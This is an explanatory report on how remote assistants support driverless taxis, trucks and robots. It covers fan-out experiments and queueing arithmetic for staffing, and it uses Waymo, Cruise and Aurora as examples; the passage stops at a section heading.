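# Remote assistance for robot and vehicle fleets: how a few people supervise many machines

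## What remote staff do for driverless fleets

Driverless taxis, trucks and delivery robots drive themselves most of the time, but they still encounter scenes that their software cannot interpret. The companies that run them therefore employ people, sometimes on another continent, to respond when a vehicle requests help over a wireless link. These people are called remote assistants, though companies also call them agents, operators or tacticians. The onboard hardware and software that does the driving is called the automated driving system.

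In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026). So few people can support so many vehicles only because most vehicles need no help most of the time. An assistant who is busy with another vehicle, or has only a few seconds to look, provides less protection. This casts doubt on the safety argument, common among engineers and regulators, that a person can decide when the machine is unsure.

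### The life of a request

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explainer for the public, gives the example of road workers setting out traffic cones in an unusual pattern, so that a vehicle's software cannot determine which lane is closed. The vehicle sends the remote staff a question about the cones. That message is a request, and the period in which a remote assistant deals with it is a session.

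Seven operators described parts of this process in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) wrote *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* for the driverless-truck company Aurora, and Ryan McNamara wrote Waymo's letter. McNamara explains that Waymo's software matches each request with a free person from a shared pool. Waymo certifies its remote assistants separately for each type of request, from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they can receive only the types they are certified for.

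The remote assistant sees live video from the vehicle's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The assistant may only need to confirm that a lane is closed, but can also tell the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the hardest scenes, draw a path for it. Vehicles from Motional, another robotaxi company, send a proposed plan along with the question. Motional's letter gives the example of a blocked pickup area, where the remote assistant might approve the vehicle's plan or suggest two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage.

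The remote worker's answer is advice. The automated driving system checks it against what the sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or refuses it. McNamara cites a vehicle that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check works well against advice that is out of date or would cause a collision. It is weaker against advice that is physically safe but mistaken, such as advice based on a misread sign, because the vehicle's own software had not settled the question the vehicle sent.

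After the session, the remote assistant returns to the pool. McNamara wrote that assistants answer requests in seconds on average. Little of that time is signal delay, which has a one-way median of about 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The assistant spends the rest of the time reading the scene and entering a reply. In the vast majority of cases, the vehicle resolves the situation itself before an answer arrives.

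### What the vehicle does while it waits

Operators differ in what their vehicles do while waiting for remote staff to respond. A Waymo vehicle keeps making its own driving decisions and may continue driving. A Motional vehicle typically comes to a safe stop and then sends its request. Interiano wrote that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's trucks, the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

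Pulling off the freeway is one way to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since adopted, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle must stop. A shoulder or a parking bay is best, but on a narrow street the vehicle may only be able to stop in its lane. California uses a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot go on until somebody retrieves it or drives it.

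The effect of a slow answer from remote staff depends on where the vehicle waits. If the vehicle has meanwhile driven on and resolved the question, the delay has no effect. A vehicle stopped on a shoulder delays its passenger or freight, while one stopped in a traffic lane also delays everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer responding to a shooting who had to move a Waymo vehicle manually. The officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the front seat and nearly a minute more, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, which is a nuisance to a taxi passenger but a long time at a shooting. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis had blocked first responders, according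 to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

A fleet operator can make slow responses from remote staff less dangerous, without hiring more people, by improving where its vehicles stop. Vehicles that reliably pull onto the shoulder can wait for help more safely than vehicles that stop in live lanes, where even excellent advice may come too late.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

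Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to help a driverless vehicle continue a trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving means doing some or all of the driving (braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear) from a distance in real time. California aligned its definitions with these after industry comments, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

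*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where human input enters the vehicle, not by what equipment the person uses. The paper divides driving software into sensing, planning and acting stages. Human input at the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance, and the automated driving system still drives. Input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. In the paper's example, a vehicle has stopped for a shadow misclassified as an obstacle. A person with a steering wheel and pedals could steer over the shadow on the screen, and the vehicle could extract from this only the information that the way is clear. This would be remote assistance, even though the person used a steering wheel.

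*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists four forms of remote assistance: modifying what the software perceives, planning a path with it, setting waypoints, and setting a trajectory. The form of help affects how long the person is unavailable to other vehicles, because correcting a label may take one click, while setting a trajectory requires a careful look at the whole scene.

In continuous monitoring, a remote person watches the vehicle's driving in real time but cannot take over any of it. Waymo's remote assistants do not do this; they see a vehicle when it sends a request. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as an inseparable part of remote driving, and as mandatory in remote assistance when the advice takes a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. If a remote assistant marks an area as drivable where the software had detected an object, the software may ignore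 the object, and nobody can then count on it to avoid a collision. The assistant has to watch until the vehicle is through. This qualifies the operators' assurance that the vehicle checks every answer, and it means that the riskiest sessions also take up the most of a remote assistant's time.

The number of staff a fleet needs depends heavily on the kind of remote work they do. Remote driving takes one person for each moving vehicle. With monitoring, one person can cover only as many vehicles as they can usefully watch, and researchers who measured this with robots found the number to be small. Event-driven assistance lets one person cover more vehicles, because they spend time on a vehicle only during a session. Seventy people supporting 3,000 vehicles have 84 seconds per vehicle each hour, which is too little for watching a car but enough for two or three short answers.

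### What sets off a request

Whether those 84 seconds are enough depends on how often vehicles send requests. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, uses "triggers" to mean conditions that exceed what a driving system is designed to handle.

The simplest way to trigger a request for remote help is with a rule, for example that the vehicle sends one whenever it reaches the limit of its permitted conditions or has stood still for a set number of seconds. Such a rule is easy to audit, but it covers only the situations its author foresaw.

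Other triggers are based on a score. The software may compute its uncertainty about an object, which is high if it assigns 55 percent to "cone" and 45 percent to "pedestrian". It may instead measure novelty, which is how far a scene is from anything in its training data. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes connecting to a person when the vehicle is uncertain how to get through a situation safely and legally.

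Another approach is to predict failure directly, by estimating the probability that the vehicle's current plan will end in a collision or a long stall. Measures of novelty, uncertainty and predicted failure can disagree. A person in a dinosaur costume on the sidewalk is novel but usually harmless. Software that confidently misreads an ordinary-looking scene produces a low uncertainty score when help would be most useful.

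Scores and predictions need a threshold above which the vehicle sends a request. A little algebra shows where it should lie. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle goes wrong without help, *H* the harm if it does, and *c* the cost of a session, in the same units as *H*. If a person would prevent the harm, a request is worth sending when

*p* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *H*.

If the harm from a mistake is a thousand times as great as the burden of a remote session, the vehicle should send a request whenever the risk is above one in a thousand. About 999 in 1,000 of the requests that only just pass that threshold will be unnecessary. Sensible caution therefore produces many false alarms when mistakes are this harmful. Waymo's practice is consistent with this reasoning, since its vehicles may send a request in an ambiguous scene even when the automated driving system can confidently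 proceed.

The weak point in the formula is *c*, which varies with how busy the remote assistants are. While some are free, a needless request costs half a minute of wages. Once all of them are busy, it also delays every vehicle behind it in the queue, and one of those may be stopped in front of a fire station. A threshold that engineers set on a quiet day doesn't account for these delays.

Raising the threshold for requesting help saves staff time but risks a vehicle driving on when it should have sent a request. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state had barred the company's vehicles from its freeways from November 11, 2026, after two incidents. In one, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. A missed request can cause this kind of harm, whether or not those vehicles requested help.

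A lower threshold for requesting help can add a lot of work for remote staff. If each of 3,000 vehicles sends one needless request an hour, and each request takes a remote assistant 30 seconds, that adds up to 90,000 seconds of work every hour. One person can work only 3,600 seconds in an hour, so these requests alone would occupy 25 people full time, more than a third of a staff of 70.

This figure of 25 is an offered load, the number of requests per unit of time multiplied by the average session length. It gives the average number of remote assistants who would be busy if no vehicle ever had to wait. A threshold low enough to produce two needless requests an hour would double it to 50, and halving the session length would bring it back to 25. The load includes only the time people spend on requests, so a request that the vehicle withdraws before anyone opens it adds nothing, while one withdrawn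 as a person studies the video adds the time already spent. A load of 25 needs more than 25 people, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue soon forms when staff have no slack.

### Three meanings of the staffing ratio

Public debate centers on the staffing ratio (the number of machines per remote assistant) and seldom covers offered load. People use "staffing ratio" for three different counts.

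One measure is the whole-fleet ratio, the number of vehicles per remote assistant. Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios from the Senate as confidential, but its published figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty give about 43 vehicles per assistant. The ratio falls to about ten if it counts every assistant employed, because keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week.

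The in-service ratio leaves out vehicles that are charging, under repair or parked in a depot. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about eight miles per vehicle for each hour of the week, so many of the vehicles were probably standing still at any given moment. If half the vehicles were in service, the ratio would be about 21.

The assigned ratio is the number of machines for which one named person is responsible during a shift. It suits a control room where each worker watches a fixed group of vehicles. In a pool like Waymo's, there is no obvious number to assign, because a remote assistant deals with one vehicle during a session and none between sessions. A legal cap on assigned vehicles could therefore tightly restrict the control room but have no effect on the pool.

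Even a carefully stated ratio of vehicles to assistants is not enough to predict how long a vehicle will wait for help. Two fleets could each have 3,000 vehicles, 70 remote assistants on duty and sessions of 30 seconds. If each vehicle in the first fleet sends one request an hour, an average of 25 assistants are busy at any time, and somebody is nearly always free. If each vehicle in the second sends three, handling the requests would take 75 assistants, more than the 70 on duty, so the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

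## How many robots one person can run: the fan-out experiments

More than twenty years ago, roboticists studied a smaller version of the staffing problem, with one person, one screen and a handful of robots. They used the term fan-out for the number of robots a person could run at once without performance falling. Their formula for it, like offered load, depends on how often a machine needs a person and for how long. Later experiments showed that people can run fewer robots than the formula predicts, often because they don't notice that a machine needs them.

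### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) begins with what happens when a person ignores a robot. Its example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. The longer the person leaves it alone, the less progress it makes on average. Neglect time (NT) is how long an unattended robot stays above a chosen minimum level of performance. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back above that level.

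Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. The number of robots that would fill all of it is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

A robot that runs for 600 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 21, because the person can help one robot while the other 20 run. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one, and remote driving takes one person for each moving vehicle.

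Longer neglect times and shorter interactions both raise fan-out, but Olsen and Goodrich warned against pursuing neglect time alone. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. They saw shortening the interaction as the key to a better interface, though this is hard because most of the effort is thinking. The person has to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan what it should do and enter the command. Choosing and understanding take longer as the number of robots grows. They thought understanding each new situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

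### Racing simulated robots through a maze

A year later, in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula on simulated robots. They first measured neglect time without a user, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming, and gave them short errands because they didn't trust robots with long ones.

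Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stalls or receives another, and divided it by interaction time. For a robot that keeps moving while the person instructs it, this gives the same answer as the original formula. If the robot stands still during the interaction, the answer is one lower, or 20 in the example.

In the main experiment, Olsen and Wood had eight people race each other for cash prizes, because earlier volunteers had made little effort. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and had to find ten targets in an unexplored maze. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. It was 1.46 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 for robots that planned a path around them. In a second competition with fewer obstacles, fan-out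 for the planning robots reached 9.09. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot, the task and the person, so a figure from one setting is a poor predictor of fan-out in another.

Olsen and Wood could not time the participants' thinking, so they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out. All three types of robot had the same controls, so their interaction times should have matched, and in the first race they did, to within statistical error. In a later race with bouncing robots at different speeds, however, the calculated interaction time was 2.53 when people kept 1.62 robots moving and 3.51 when they kept 4.44 moving. Each robot therefore took about 39 percent more interaction time in the larger group. A fan-out estimate based on the time needed to help a single robot will be too high for a person running ten.

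### Waiting in a queue and waiting unnoticed

The formula leaves no gap between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the person starts helping. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added that gap as a waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell counted the time a person takes to understand the scene again as part of interaction time, but it lowers fan-out just as waiting does. In the example, another 30 seconds of either doubles the denominator to 60 seconds and cuts the fan-out from 21 to 11.

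They measured these delays with 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds and waits in the queue 35 seconds. Waits that the participant had not noticed averaged 264 seconds. The software logged these only when the participant was not doing another task. With the delays included, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent.

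The 36 percent fall came with the most automated version of the software, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed it. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Participants who used it became so absorbed in future conflicts that they missed current problems. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak evidence, but the finding that most of the delay came from not noticing uses data from all 12 participants.

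Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction, but Newcastle University (2024) reported an experiment that gives some idea of how long it takes. Remote drivers who had been absorbed in a reading task reacted 5.3 seconds later on average when an automated vehicle needed them, and took 4.2 seconds longer to make strategic decisions. Adding just the 5.3 seconds to the 30-second interaction in the example lowers the fan-out from 21 to 18.

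### What happens to people as machines are added

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the formula to predict how many inspection drones one pilot could supervise, then tested fleets smaller and larger than that number. In their trials, each simulated drone needed the pilot about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones through a mixed-reality headset, for seven minutes per fleet. The researchers froze the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

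| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Total coverage rose from about 198 points with five drones to 382 with ten and 482 with 15. Choosing a fleet size by coverage alone would ignore the loss of awareness, most of which had already happened at ten drones, just under the predicted limit. One pilot described giving up on improving routes in the larger fleets and stepping in only when the autopilot could not solve a problem. Because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely, the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

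The formula partly explains why awareness fell before the limit. At the calculated fan-out, the person has no free time, because 21 robots at 30 seconds each fill the whole 630-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With that ceiling, the limit falls from 21 robots to about 15, and from 10.6 drones to about seven. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and treat five to ten as the practical range.

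Experiments with road vehicles give similar numbers for continuous monitoring. In *Overloaded underloaded or in control*, 24 participants each watched three to nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. They only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to someone else, so the time spent helping did not affect the result. Coventry University concluded that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the person monitoring them.

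An experiment on answering requests comes closer to the work of Waymo's assistants. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide simulated vehicles through highway road works. One to four requests arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to handle them all. Average workload rose from 5.50 on a 20-point scale with one request to 9.54 with four. With more requests, participants left more unresolved and vehicles waited longer for attention. The guidance also got worse. A measure of how far vehicles strayed from the middle of their lanes was 17 percent higher with two requests than with one, and 25 percent higher with four.

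The form of help mattered almost as much as the number of requests. Workload averaged 9.74 when participants drew a path with the mouse and 6.06 when they chose among paths the software proposed. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. This limits how many vehicles a person should help at once, but even a fleet of hundreds may seldom send three requests together. A pool like Waymo's, in which an assistant handles one vehicle per session, avoids the loss of quality by making a second vehicle wait.

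### Alerts that are sometimes wrong

People lose a lot of time by not noticing problems. An alert can help, but its value depends on what triggers it. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so in a windstorm the guard sees waving trees. A robot with a broken wheel could take up all of a person's attention in the same way, because it always appears to need help but never benefits from it.

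Participants in the Coventry research said that timely information from the vehicles helped them decide, but that too many messages became distracting. For a follow-up study, *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell added a timer for stationary vehicles and a visual alert that appeared ten seconds after a vehicle halted. People made fewer unnecessary interventions with the alert. Cars often stop for ordinary reasons, and the alert may have helped people judge when a stop had lasted long enough to deserve concern.

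Alerts can use touch instead of adding to what people already have to look at. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared visual warnings with haptic (touch-based) ones. Haptic warnings, alone or combined with visual ones, improved participants' awareness of hazards without raising their workload.

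Even with better signals, a cautious threshold produces many unnecessary requests. An assistant who has approved hundreds of them may only glance at the next one, and the resulting drop of a few seconds in interaction time would look like an improvement.

### Where the formula fails for a shared pool

Offered load equals fleet size divided by fan-out. A vehicle that sends one 30-second request an hour has a neglect time of 3,570 seconds and a fan-out of 120. Dividing 3,000 such vehicles by 120 gives the offered load of 25 calculated earlier.

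Twenty-five people would be enough only if requests arrived at perfectly steady intervals. A person with 21 robots can keep up only if one robot needs help every 30 seconds, just as the previous one resumes work. Suppose instead that the robots need help at random, independent moments and always get it at once. At any given time, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of the 21 robots needs help, which would leave a single person idle, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do, which would keep at least one robot waiting. Real requests can be more tightly bunched, because one road closure may stop several vehicles.

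Such clashes can happen even if robots take up little of a person's time on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual tasks, used measurements from a single robot to estimate that ten would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014), Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues adapted fan-out into a model that predicts overload as it develops, instead of a single maximum number of robots for the whole job. Pooling assistants reduces the problem because any free assistant can take the next request, but it doesn't help when everyone is busy.

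The formula also depends on someone or something detecting that a machine needs help. In a pool that answers requests, the vehicle's software has to do this. That should remove most of the long unnoticed waits that Cummings and Mitchell recorded, provided the software detects the problem. If it doesn't, no supervisor is watching to catch it. A company that estimates neglect time from the intervals between requests will count a vehicle that drives into a closed road without requesting help as one that needs none, so worse self-diagnosis would raise the calculated fan-out.

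Reorientation also works differently in a pool. A supervisor with four aircraft returns to machines whose recent history is familiar, whereas a remote assistant is usually seeing the vehicle for the first time and must work out the scene from the beginning. The assistant has to do this in every session, but it need not take longer as the fleet grows, because the assistant isn't keeping track of the other vehicles. In this respect, the formula's fixed interaction time fits a pool better than it fit the robot races.

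Its treatment of delay suits a pool less well. A maze robot that stands still for a minute loses a minute's work, so the average wait is a fair measure of the loss. On a road, the average can hide the waits that matter most. If every vehicle in one fleet waits 30 seconds, while in another 19 out of 20 get an immediate answer and the last stands in the road for ten minutes, the two fleets have the same average wait and the same fan-out.

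## Cruise in 2023 and the arithmetic of a shared pool

Fan-out doesn't account for the waits that build up when several machines need help at once. Estimating those waits requires a queueing model with two inputs that robotaxi companies seldom publish: the share of time their cars spend in remote assistance sessions and the number of cars per assistant. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, released both in November 2023.

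### What the press reported and what Cruise replied

A Cruise car ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Cruise then paused its entire fleet, according to Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*. Soon afterwards, Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz and Yiwen Lu reported in the New York Times that Cruise workers intervened to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. The technology blog DSHR (2023), in *Robotaxi Economics*, considered the economics to be the most devastating part of the article.

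Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the web forum Hacker News that remote assistants were helping the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. He said the newspaper had counted how often cars opened a session, and that the cars resolved many of those sessions themselves before a person looked. Many others, he said, were requests for confirmation that took seconds, while some took longer. A spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes both replies.

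The two mileage ranges overlap, although Teslarati treated Cruise's figure as a correction. The staffing figures are also compatible, since operations workers presumably include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. The disagreement was about what happened in a session. "Intervened" suggests a person rescuing a car, whereas Testo described assistants who supplied wayfinding information and never controlled the car.

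But Cruise's own figure had risen. GM Authority's *Remote Human Supervision May Be Required For Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) had put the human share at less than 1 percent of driving time. Harder streets, a lower threshold for requesting help or a different way of counting could each explain the increase.

Cruise's 2023 figures give a rough length for a remote assistance session. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) gives an average speed of about 22 kilometers (14 miles) an hour on San Francisco's main streets. At that speed a car covers 4.5 miles in about 20 minutes, so it sends about three requests an hour. Three percent of that time is about 35 seconds per session, and the ends of Cruise's ranges give 21 and 53 seconds. If Cruise counted time spent waiting for a person as part of the session, the actual help was shorter.

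General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024, as Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*. The figures are still enough to calculate how long a car would wait.

### One remote assistant and twenty cars

Suppose one remote assistant is responsible for 20 cars on the road, each of which needs help 3 percent of the time. The offered load is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, so the assistant is busy 60 percent of the time. Requests arrive regardless of whether the assistant is free, so about 60 percent of them arrive during another car's session and have to wait.

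For more than one assistant, the usual tool is Erlang C, a formula from 1917 that call centers use to decide how many people to put on a shift. Let *a* be the offered load and *m* the number of assistants, with *m* greater than *a*. The probability that a request has to wait is

*C* = *T* / (*S* + *T*),

where *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵐ⁻¹/(*m* − 1)! and *T* = (*a*ᵐ/*m*!) × *m*/(*m* − *a*).

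*S* is the sum of the relative likelihoods of all situations in which at least one assistant is free, and *T* is the same sum for situations in which all assistants are busy. With one assistant, the formula reduces to *C* = *a*, or 0.6 in the example. The average wait over all requests, measured in session lengths, is *C* / (*m* − *a*), which here is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 session lengths, or about 52 seconds. Cars that have to wait spend an average of 2.5 session lengths in the queue.

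Long waits are fairly common when one assistant supports 20 cars. About one request in 12 waits more than five session lengths, or nearly three minutes. Goodall gives a typical call-center target of answering 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. The assistant would answer about 52 percent of requests in that time.

The result also depends heavily on where the true values fall within Cruise's ranges. With 15 cars that need help 2 percent of the time, the load is 0.3 and the average wait is 0.43 session lengths. With 20 cars at 4 percent, the load is 0.8, less than three times as high, but the average wait is four session lengths, more than nine times as long. Waits grow this steeply because the denominator, *m* − *a*, is the spare capacity, which shrinks toward zero as the assistant becomes fully occupied.

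Erlang C holds only when requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and session lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short sessions and a few long ones. Any free assistant must also be able to take any request, and every vehicle must stay in the queue until its turn comes.

Real fleets depart from these conditions in ways that can shorten or lengthen waits. Cruise's cars often resolved their own problem and left the queue, which shortens the wait for the others. Waymo's separate certifications can leave one person idle while a request of another type waits. The most important condition is independence, which is least certain in large fleets, where the formula gives its most reassuring results.

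### Why larger pools need fewer people per car

Testo gave a typical ratio and did not say that Cruise assigned each assistant to particular cars. That arrangement would have been wasteful. If all the assistants share all the cars, a request waits only when every assistant is busy. The table applies Erlang C to pools of different sizes, with each car needing help 3 percent of the time.

| Cars on the road | Remote assistants | Cars per assistant | Requests that wait | Average wait, in session lengths |
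|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 2.4% | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 68 | 29 | 23% | 0.03 |

In the first three rows, each worker is busy 60 percent of the time and the in-service ratio is 20. The share of requests that wait still falls from 60 percent to 2.4 percent as the pool grows to 400 cars, the New York Times's figure for Cruise's fleet. In the last row, the operator uses the advantages of scale to employ fewer people. A little more than a fifth of requests wait, but the average wait over all requests is only about a second. About one request in 13,000 waits longer than a full session length.

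If the 2,000 cars were split into 100 separate groups of 20, each group would need two assistants, or 200 people in all, to bring the share of requests that wait down to 14 percent. A single pool for all the cars would achieve almost the same result with 70 people.

The saving comes from the way random variation averages out. If there were always enough assistants, the number busy at any moment would vary around the offered load with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that load. For a load of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.77, larger than the load itself. For a load of 60 it is 7.7, or 13 percent of the load. A pool therefore needs enough people to carry the average load plus a reserve that grows only with the square root:

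*m* = *a* + *β*√*a*.

*β* reflects how much the operator wants to avoid queues. With 68 assistants for a load of 60, it is about 1.03. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) describes this square-root staffing rule as a way to keep staff almost fully busy and average waits negligible in a very large system. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) sets out a theorem by Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt that the share of requests that wait approaches a constant as the system grows with *β* held fixed. The waits themselves keep getting shorter.

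With the same *β*, a fleet of 8,000 cars would have a load of 240 and need 256 assistants. The load quadruples, but the reserve only doubles, from eight to 16. The ratio improves only from 29 cars per assistant to 31, because the smaller fleet already gets most of the benefit of pooling. It can never exceed 33, since 33 cars at 3 percent fully occupy one person. Past a certain size, an operator can raise the ratio further only by shortening sessions or building cars that need less help. Waymo's whole-fleet figure of about 43 cars per assistant implies that its cars need help less than Cruise's 3 percent of the time, unless many of them are parked.

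The rule also leaves out the effect of workload on an assistant's performance. In the pool of 68, each person is in a session 88 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent ceiling from the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Staying within 70 percent would take 86 assistants for 2,000 cars, or about 23 cars each. In a large pool, fatigue and attention may therefore limit the number of cars per assistant well before waiting times do.

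### When the cars need help for the same reason

The square-root reserve covers chance variation around a known average, but not an error in the average itself. Suppose the load forecast is typically off by 10 percent. For a load of 60, the error is six, about as large as the random variation. For a load of 600, the error is 60, while the random variation is only 24. The reserve then has to grow almost in proportion to the load, and most of the benefit of scale disappears.

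Researchers on call centers and similar services have studied this problem. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* treats the average arrival rate as random, because forecasts are imperfect, and works out how that changes the square-root rule. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* starts from the finding that real arrivals often vary more than the standard model allows, and relates the variance to a power of the mean. The square-root rule is right if the variance grows in proportion to the mean, but the reserve has to be a fixed percentage of the load if the variance grows with the square of the mean. Powers between these two give intermediate rules.

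An event that makes many cars need help at once is worse than a poor forecast. Suppose a storm or power failure triples the rate at which 2,000 cars request help. The offered load rises to 180, but there are only 68 assistants. The Erlang C formula does not apply, because it requires more assistants than load. Every 35 seconds, the length of a session, 180 requests arrive and the assistants complete 68, so the queue grows by 112 and keeps growing until demand falls.

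An efficient pool is more exposed to a rise in demand than a wasteful one. A pool of 68 people with a load of 60 can absorb a 13 percent rise before the queue starts to grow without limit, and the pool of 256 for 8,000 cars can absorb less than 7 percent. At Cruise's ratio of 20 cars per assistant, 2,000 cars would have 100 assistants instead of 68. The extra 32 would look like waste on an ordinary day, but with them the pool could absorb a two-thirds rise in demand.

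Goodall tested a sudden emergency and found much milder effects. He imagined that all driving in the United States was automated, with one national pool of assistants staffed for the busiest hour. He then assumed that an attack like that of September 11, 2001 put a million more vehicles on the road. In the busiest hour of the night shift, 57 percent of requests were not answered immediately, but the average wait was only eight seconds. During the day shift, the average wait was under a second.

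These waits are short because Goodall's scenario added only a million vehicles, about 6 percent, to the 17.7 million already on the road at night, and assumed that each would keep requesting help at its usual rate. People fleeing a city would probably meet closed streets, dead traffic signals and police directing traffic by hand, so requests per car would rise as well. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 later produced a surge of that kind. Goodall also assumed that requests were independent, which is why tightening the reliability target from one failure per hundred hours to one per billion hours added just 6.3 percent to the staff in his model.

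### A fleet can run out of cars to get stuck

Erlang C also leaves out the size of the fleet, because it assumes an unlimited supply of customers. But a car that is already waiting does not usually send a second request, so each stuck car slightly reduces the flow of new requests. The finite-fleet correction makes the arrival rate proportional to the number of cars still running. Each car alternates between running and needing help, as the robots do in the fan-out formula.

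For one assistant and 20 cars, the correction lowers the share of requests that wait from 60 to 55 percent, and the average wait from 1.5 to 1.1 session lengths. The correction makes little difference in a large pool on a normal day, because few cars are in the queue at any time.

During a surge, this correction limits the queue. When the request rate triples, each running car sends 0.09 requests per session length. The queue stops growing when about 756 cars (68 / 0.09) are still running, because 68 assistants can handle the requests from that many. Another 68 cars are in sessions, and the remaining 1,176 or so wait about ten minutes each. Well over half the fleet is then out of action, and any of those cars standing in traffic lanes hold up the vehicles behind them.

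Even if the request rate returned to normal at that point, the same 68 assistants would need about half an hour to clear the queue. The queue would shrink quickly at first, because so many cars would be stuck that few new requests would come in. It would shrink more slowly as cars resumed driving and sent requests again.

These figures are based on the assumption that waiting cars stay stopped until an assistant helps. A fleet whose cars often start moving again without help would recover faster. Shorter sessions also help during a surge, but assistants dealing with unfamiliar scenes across a city are likely to need more time per session, which raises the load further.

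### Requests that arrive in batches

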